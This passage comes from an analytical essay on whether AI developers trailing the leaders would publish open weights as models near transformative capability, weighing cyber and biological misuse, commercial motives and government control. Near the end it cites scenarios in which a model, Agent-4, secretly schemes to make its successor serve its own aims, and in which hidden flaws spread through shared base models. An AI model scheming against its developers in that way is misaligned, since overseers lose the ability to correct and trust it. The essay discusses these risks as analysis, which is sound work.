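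An attacker who can't download a suitable model might use a closed one instead, so releasing an open-weight model adds only the harm that would not have happened anyway. But an open-weight model can add much more danger than a closed model with the same score on a hacking test, because only the closed model's developer can watch for attacks and stop them.

The case for defence is similarly limited, because defenders don't always need open weights. Thinking Machines notes that in April 2026 Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws across all the major operating systems and browsers. Open weights most help defenders whom closed developers don't serve well, such as a company that cannot send its code to an outsider or a small organization that cannot get access to the strongest closed models.

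Defenders with access to closed models also get a head start. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If open models lag by L months, and defenders need P months to find a flaw, fix it and install the fix everywhere, users are exposed for

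P − L

months, or not at all if P is smaller than L. With a lag of five months, a phone whose owner gets the fix within two months is protected in time. A hospital machine that gets it after a year is exposed for seven months.

Fixes can even help attackers, because they reveal where a flaw is. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that an open-weight model could exploit security flaws after software developers had published the fixes but before they had distributed them to users. Faster updates would reduce the danger from both closed and open models, but the developer of a closed model can also restrict access to it while users install the fixes.

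### Why biological weapons are different

The argument that open models help defenders is weaker for biological weapons. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days. A new disease may require a vaccine that scientists have to develop and test and factories have to produce in huge quantities. The United States first authorized a Covid-19 vaccine about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was exceptionally fast. A lead of a few months over open models would not give defenders enough time.

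AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models already outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. These results do not show that a beginner could make a weapon, which would also take materials, equipment and practical skill. Zuckerberg's point that such attacks have been rare is also reassuring, but less so if a lack of skill held people back and models now provide some of that skill.

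Removing training data may work better for biology than it did for hacking. Most programmers want a model that understands software flaws because they have to fix such flaws, while few customers need detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens. A developer could leave out that material without making the model much less useful to most customers, and vaccine researchers could get help from a closed model under supervision. Thinking Machines still considers it an open research question whether this works. If it does, followers could reduce one of the worst risks at little commercial cost, so they would be much more likely to do it voluntarily than to withhold a whole model.

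## Would followers still release weights near transformative capability?

Followers have so far released models that help people do their jobs. A transformative model could do most of those jobs itself, including building a better model. No follower has had such a model yet, so the evidence on whether one would release it comes from economic reasoning, executives' statements and a few detailed scenarios.

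### Which motives would last?

Many motives for releasing open weights depend on people outside the company, who buy its complementary products, improve its model or apply for its jobs. A company whose AI can do most of this work needs them less.

| Motive | Near transformative capability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising and apps | Much weaker | The company can use the model to enter other businesses itself |
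| Cloud rental | Weaker | Customers would probably fill every computer anyway |
| Chip sales | Lasts best | Nvidia wants many customers rather than a few giants |
| Recruiting | Weaker, except for a few people | AI does most of the research |
| Outside improvements | Much weaker | The company's own AI can make them |
| Setting a standard | Weaker | AI makes it cheap to switch models |
| State influence | Could reverse | Sharing earns more goodwill, but secrecy brings more power |

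An advertising company like Meta gains when free models help people make more posts and adverts. A transformative model could also let Meta design medicines or write business software to sell. The sales it gives up by publishing (S in the release condition) would then extend to everything the model can make, because anyone who downloaded the weights could compete for them.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, illustrates how little help such a company might need from outside volunteers. Its fictional leading developer, OpenBrain, runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which together do as much work as 50,000 of the best human programmers would at 30 times their normal speed.

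The effect on recruiting is less clear. In the same scenario, most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute usefully by June 2027, but research would still slow by half without humans. The few researchers whose work still mattered would have great bargaining power, and some might insist on openness. They would also know secrets that rivals wanted, so their employer would have a strong reason to pay them to keep quiet.

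Selling computing seems more likely to last as a motive for releasing weights if cloud companies have spare computers. Somebody has to run the copies, so publishing a model can bring a cloud company customers, but not if every computer is already in use. Free weights might still push up rental prices, but other clouds would share that gain.

Nvidia might also sell every chip it could get made, with or without open models, so its better reason to support them is to avoid depending on a few customers. A company that pulled far ahead could demand lower prices or use its AI to design its own chips. Nvidia would be safer if hundreds of organizations had strong models and needed hardware to run them. But Nvidia would first have to build a transformative Nemotron, and it might then earn more by keeping it private and using it to design chips.

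### What exclusive use is worth

A company that publishes a model's weights can still use the model for research. It loses only the advantage of exclusive access, and the size of that advantage depends on what its rivals already have.

Let m be the number of months of ordinary research that the company completes in one month with its model, and r the number that a rival completes with its own tools. If the company keeps the weights private for T months, it gains

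T × (m − r)

months of ordinary research on that rival. Publishing would remove the gain if the rival had enough computers to use the model equally well.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI makes algorithmic research 25 times as fast by August 2027. DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company two months behind, works 10 times as fast as it would without AI. Suppose a third company works three times as fast as it would without AI. If DeepCent keeps its weights private for two months, it gains a lead over that company equal to 14 months of research without AI. OpenBrain already has a better model, so DeepCent has much less to lose by showing OpenBrain its own. A follower worried about helping rivals (R) would therefore worry mainly about other followers.

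Zuckerberg was describing ordinary competition when he called even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable". If AI made research ten times as fast, those two months would be worth 20 months of research at its usual pace.

In the same essay for Meta, he describes a more extreme case. A self-improving system might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power. Its owner could then have more effective computing than everyone else combined. If the owner has a share x of the world's computing and its system makes that computing e times as effective, this happens when

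e × x > 1 − x

With e at 100, the owner needs only about 1% of the world's computing. If the improvement was in the model itself, publishing the weights would let everyone else catch up. This would do much to prevent one company from dominating, but the company would have to give up its largest advantage ever.

In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", according to The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI*. His safety warning about what to open-source came in the same policy paper, but self-improvement would also be a commercial reason for caution. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a developer gets the same private benefits from restricting access whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer.

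Exclusive use of a model is worth less to a company with few computers. In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of its next model in September 2027, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human. Research speeds up only about fiftyfold, because there isn't enough computing power for all the experiments. A company like Moonshot, which has struggled to serve its own customers, could not make full use of a private research model. But it could sell exclusive access to a richer company, so it would still lose something by releasing the weights.

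Leaders could also change a follower's incentives by withholding their own models. A developer gives up little revenue by giving away a second-best model, because customers can already buy something better. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own research, and for several months customers cannot buy them. A follower that was still behind could then have the best model on sale, and would have much more to gain by selling it. In the scenario, the trailing American companies do release their own products during this period.

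### Would governments let the weights out?

A government might stop a release that a company wanted to make. Alex He forecasts that China will become more protective as it catches up, based partly on reports that Beijing is trying to stop AI specialists from leaving the country and on its cancellation of Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus. Neither action stopped anyone from publishing weights, but both show that Beijing will intervene when it thinks a valuable part of the industry might leave. Its draft export procedure would let it block weight releases too.

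In *AI 2027*, the US and Chinese governments treat weights like military secrets. China has moved 40% of its AI computing into one secure zone by February 2027, when it steals the weights of Agent-2, a model built by the US company OpenBrain. The White House responds by adding military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. Governments this protective would hardly let another company post an equivalent model on Hugging Face.

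Interconnects predicts that each stronger closed model will prompt new claims that an open version must never exist. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) mentions a poll in which AI experts were split over banning future open models that could help people create weapons of mass destruction.

Lambert also argues in Interconnects that bans cannot work, because another government could train a similar model and publish it. This argument is good for today's models but weaker for a transformative one, because few governments could build such a model and those that could would have the same reasons to keep it secret.

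A government whose companies are behind has a better reason to allow a release, since a public model makes the leader's private one less valuable. It may also want foreign companies to keep using its country's technology. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* describes policies that hold back American open-weight developers as the greatest potential threat to America's lead. But a government can get much of the influence that comes from foreign use with slightly older models, without letting companies publish one that might give its own army or laboratories an advantage.

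### Why a follower might publish anyway

A follower that expects to lose may prefer that nobody wins. Suppose it has a probability p of overtaking the leader, which would be worth V, and gets nothing if the leader wins. If it publishes its model, it gives up that chance but prevents a monopoly, which leaves it with a business worth B. It gains by publishing if

B > p × V

With B at $60 billion and V at $2 trillion, a company should publish if its chance of winning is below 3%. These figures are invented, but a company with little hope of winning could plausibly choose to publish.

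Publishing might not prevent the monopoly. At OpenBrain's speed in *AI 2027*, a model two months behind is missing 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, so most customers might still choose the leader. Each follower would also prefer that another follower make the sacrifice of publishing. The trailing American companies in the scenario resist in ways that sacrifice less. They sell their own models and ask the government to slow OpenBrain down. They could also share their weights privately with one another. Publishing is most likely to prevent a monopoly when the leader is only slightly ahead and progress is still fairly slow.

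Customers will also want models that nobody can take away. According to Commey, a US memorandum on national-security AI from June 2026 requires agencies to prevent vendors from unilaterally disabling or materially changing important systems. Access also mattered in July, when Hugging Face was investigating a break-in and closed models refused to analyse records of the attack because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's team finished the analysis with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the evidence from reaching an outside AI company.

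The industry letter that Microsoft (2026) organized similarly presents open weights as a way to give Americans "greater control over the technology they rely on." Microsoft also rents out the computers that many Americans would use to run those models.

However, Mistral's contracts show that a private copy is enough for such customers. Commey suggests that critical organizations keep an approved model on their own computers, and says it need not be public. Zuckerberg's proposal to give the US government unfinished versions of new models, so that it can prepare its defences, doesn't require a public release either.

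Customers who insisted on public weights could pay for them. Interconnects expects governments and other institutions to look for new ways to fund open models as they realize how risky it is to depend on one company. A group of countries could, for instance, pay a follower to publish its model. This seems a more reliable source of open weights than a follower's own commercial interests, though the countries would need to agree on the price and on how dangerous the release would be.

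Zuckerberg also argues more broadly that no single superintelligence can be good for everyone, because people want different things. He thinks the best protection is for people with competing aims to have powerful AI and keep one another in check. If only one person had a superhuman lawyer, he writes, that person could win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He considers it most dangerous for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that even Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, who called Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch", agreed that open-source AI is important.

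Giving everyone the same weights does not give them equal power. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, so few people can use it on their own equipment. A company with a thousand times as many chips as another could run about a thousand times as many copies of the same model. To address this, Zuckerberg proposes that Meta and other companies build enough computing capacity for everyone. People would then depend on those companies, and Meta could provide that capacity without publishing any weights. He also hopes that several laboratories will achieve self-improvement at about the same time, but does not propose publishing a self-improving system to ensure this.

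Spreading dangerous abilities can also help attackers more than defenders. Commey's model compares how long different groups would otherwise wait for a similar AI. With its illustrative numbers, a skilled attacker has a 39% chance of still lacking one after a year, and an ordinary defender has a 50% chance. A public release therefore helps the defender more than the skilled attacker, if the AI is equally useful to both. But an amateur attacker with no other way to get one gains the most. The best policy ranges from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, depending on the assumptions.

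A developer could try to give away less by publishing the weights without the tools that turn them into a working research team. Interconnects suggests that more labs might publish weights if people could do less with the weights alone. Withholding the tools would protect a developer only until others built similar ones, which a transformative model could help them do.

A follower with a lot of computing power would probably keep its first transformative model private, at least until it had a better one. A follower with little computing power and little hope of catching up would be more likely to release the weights, if its government allowed it. Both could keep releasing older and smaller models, but those would do less to limit the leader's power.

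### What the scenarios assume

Few published scenarios work out a follower's decision in any detail, so they are most useful for comparing assumptions. *AI 2027* assumes that AI automates AI research during 2027 and that a two-month lead becomes enormous. Its forecasters have since moved their central estimate for the first superhuman programmer about a year and a half later, but they still consider 2027 a serious possibility.

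Open models play almost no part in the *AI 2027* scenario, and *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* criticizes this omission. In the scenario, a retrained version of Agent-3-mini gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions for making a biological weapon. If followers were only months behind, one of them would soon have a similar model and have to decide whether to release its weights.

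In a world with far better models, a year-old model might be too weak to affect the race, and defenders with newer AI might stop anyone who misused it. This might justify the omission. But the old model would be just as dangerous as on the day its developer finished it, and better defences would not automatically protect every hospital or small country.

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (2026) assumes instead that open models will remain widely available and stay 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. It argues that many proposed defences would then fail because they depend on keeping weights away from attackers. The recent gap on broad indexes has been even shorter, but it cannot show whether followers will keep releasing weights when their models become much more valuable.

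*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) includes open-weight developers more directly. In one of its five scenarios, AI progress slows and then a closed company makes a breakthrough. OmniAI, a fictional American open-weight developer, matches it four months later. OmniAI hesitates but publishes the weights, with new protections against harmful retraining, and withholds the software that turns the model into a reliable agent. Outsiders soon build their own software. In December 2027 they also break the protections, and a wave of automated hacking follows. By mid-2028 the US, the EU and China have banned the publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure that appears in China's draft export rules.

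In another of their scenarios, "Big AI", developers close their best models earlier because of legal liability and pressure from investors. Three American companies control about 85% of the market for advanced AI by mid-2027. In a third, AI speeds up its own development and the leading companies use their best systems internally before releasing them. Özcan and colleagues assume these conditions to explore the consequences, so the scenarios are not evidence of how likely the conditions are.

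The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends, rather than predicts, an agreement between the US and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. It assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did little. The agreement would require both governments to control AI development closely, so followers would have much less freedom to release weights.

Some shorter-term forecasts are more favourable to openness. State of AI, an investor-written review, predicts that a major laboratory will return to publishing frontier models to win government support. It argues that keeping weights closed may protect a lead but allow foreign models to spread more widely. That is a plausible reason to publish a useful coding model, but a company might decide differently about one that could make its research ten times as fast.

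### How many independent developers would remain?

Open weights have made it easier to become an AI developer, as they did for the Chinese companies that started with Llama. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* reports that the number of open-weight developers has grown faster than the number of closed ones since 2023. NVIDIA's copy of the letter that Microsoft organized, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, also stresses that start-ups can build on advanced models "without training one from scratch."

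But developers that share a base model are less independent than they look. Suppose each newly trained model has a 5% chance of containing a particular hidden flaw. The chance that three developers' models all have it is 1 in 8,000 if they are trained separately and the flaws are unrelated, but 1 in 20 if they start from the same weights. In practice, separate models also share some flaws because developers train them on similar data. Still, ten companies with copies of one model would provide much less of the mutual checking Zuckerberg hopes for than ten companies with different models.

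Most newcomers also depend on someone else to publish the next model. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) depicts this as an iceberg, with the weights at the tip and unknown technology below the water. A company that downloads only the weights cannot repeat the training that produced them. If the original developer stops publishing, the newcomer has to find another base model or learn to build its own.

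Releasing the weights of a transformative model could end that dependence, because the newcomer could use the model to work out the missing methods and train a successor. The newcomer would still need many chips, so one release might create dozens of new frontier developers among cloud companies, large businesses and governments, but probably not thousands. The effects would be hard to reverse even if the original developer never published again, which gives rivals and governments a strong reason to prevent the release.

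Releasing the weights could also spread a flaw to the next generation of models. In *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-4 secretly plans to make its successor serve Agent-4's aims instead of OpenBrain's. If dozens of newcomers used the same published model to build its successors, a similar hidden flaw could end up in all of them, even though each company had trained its own weights.
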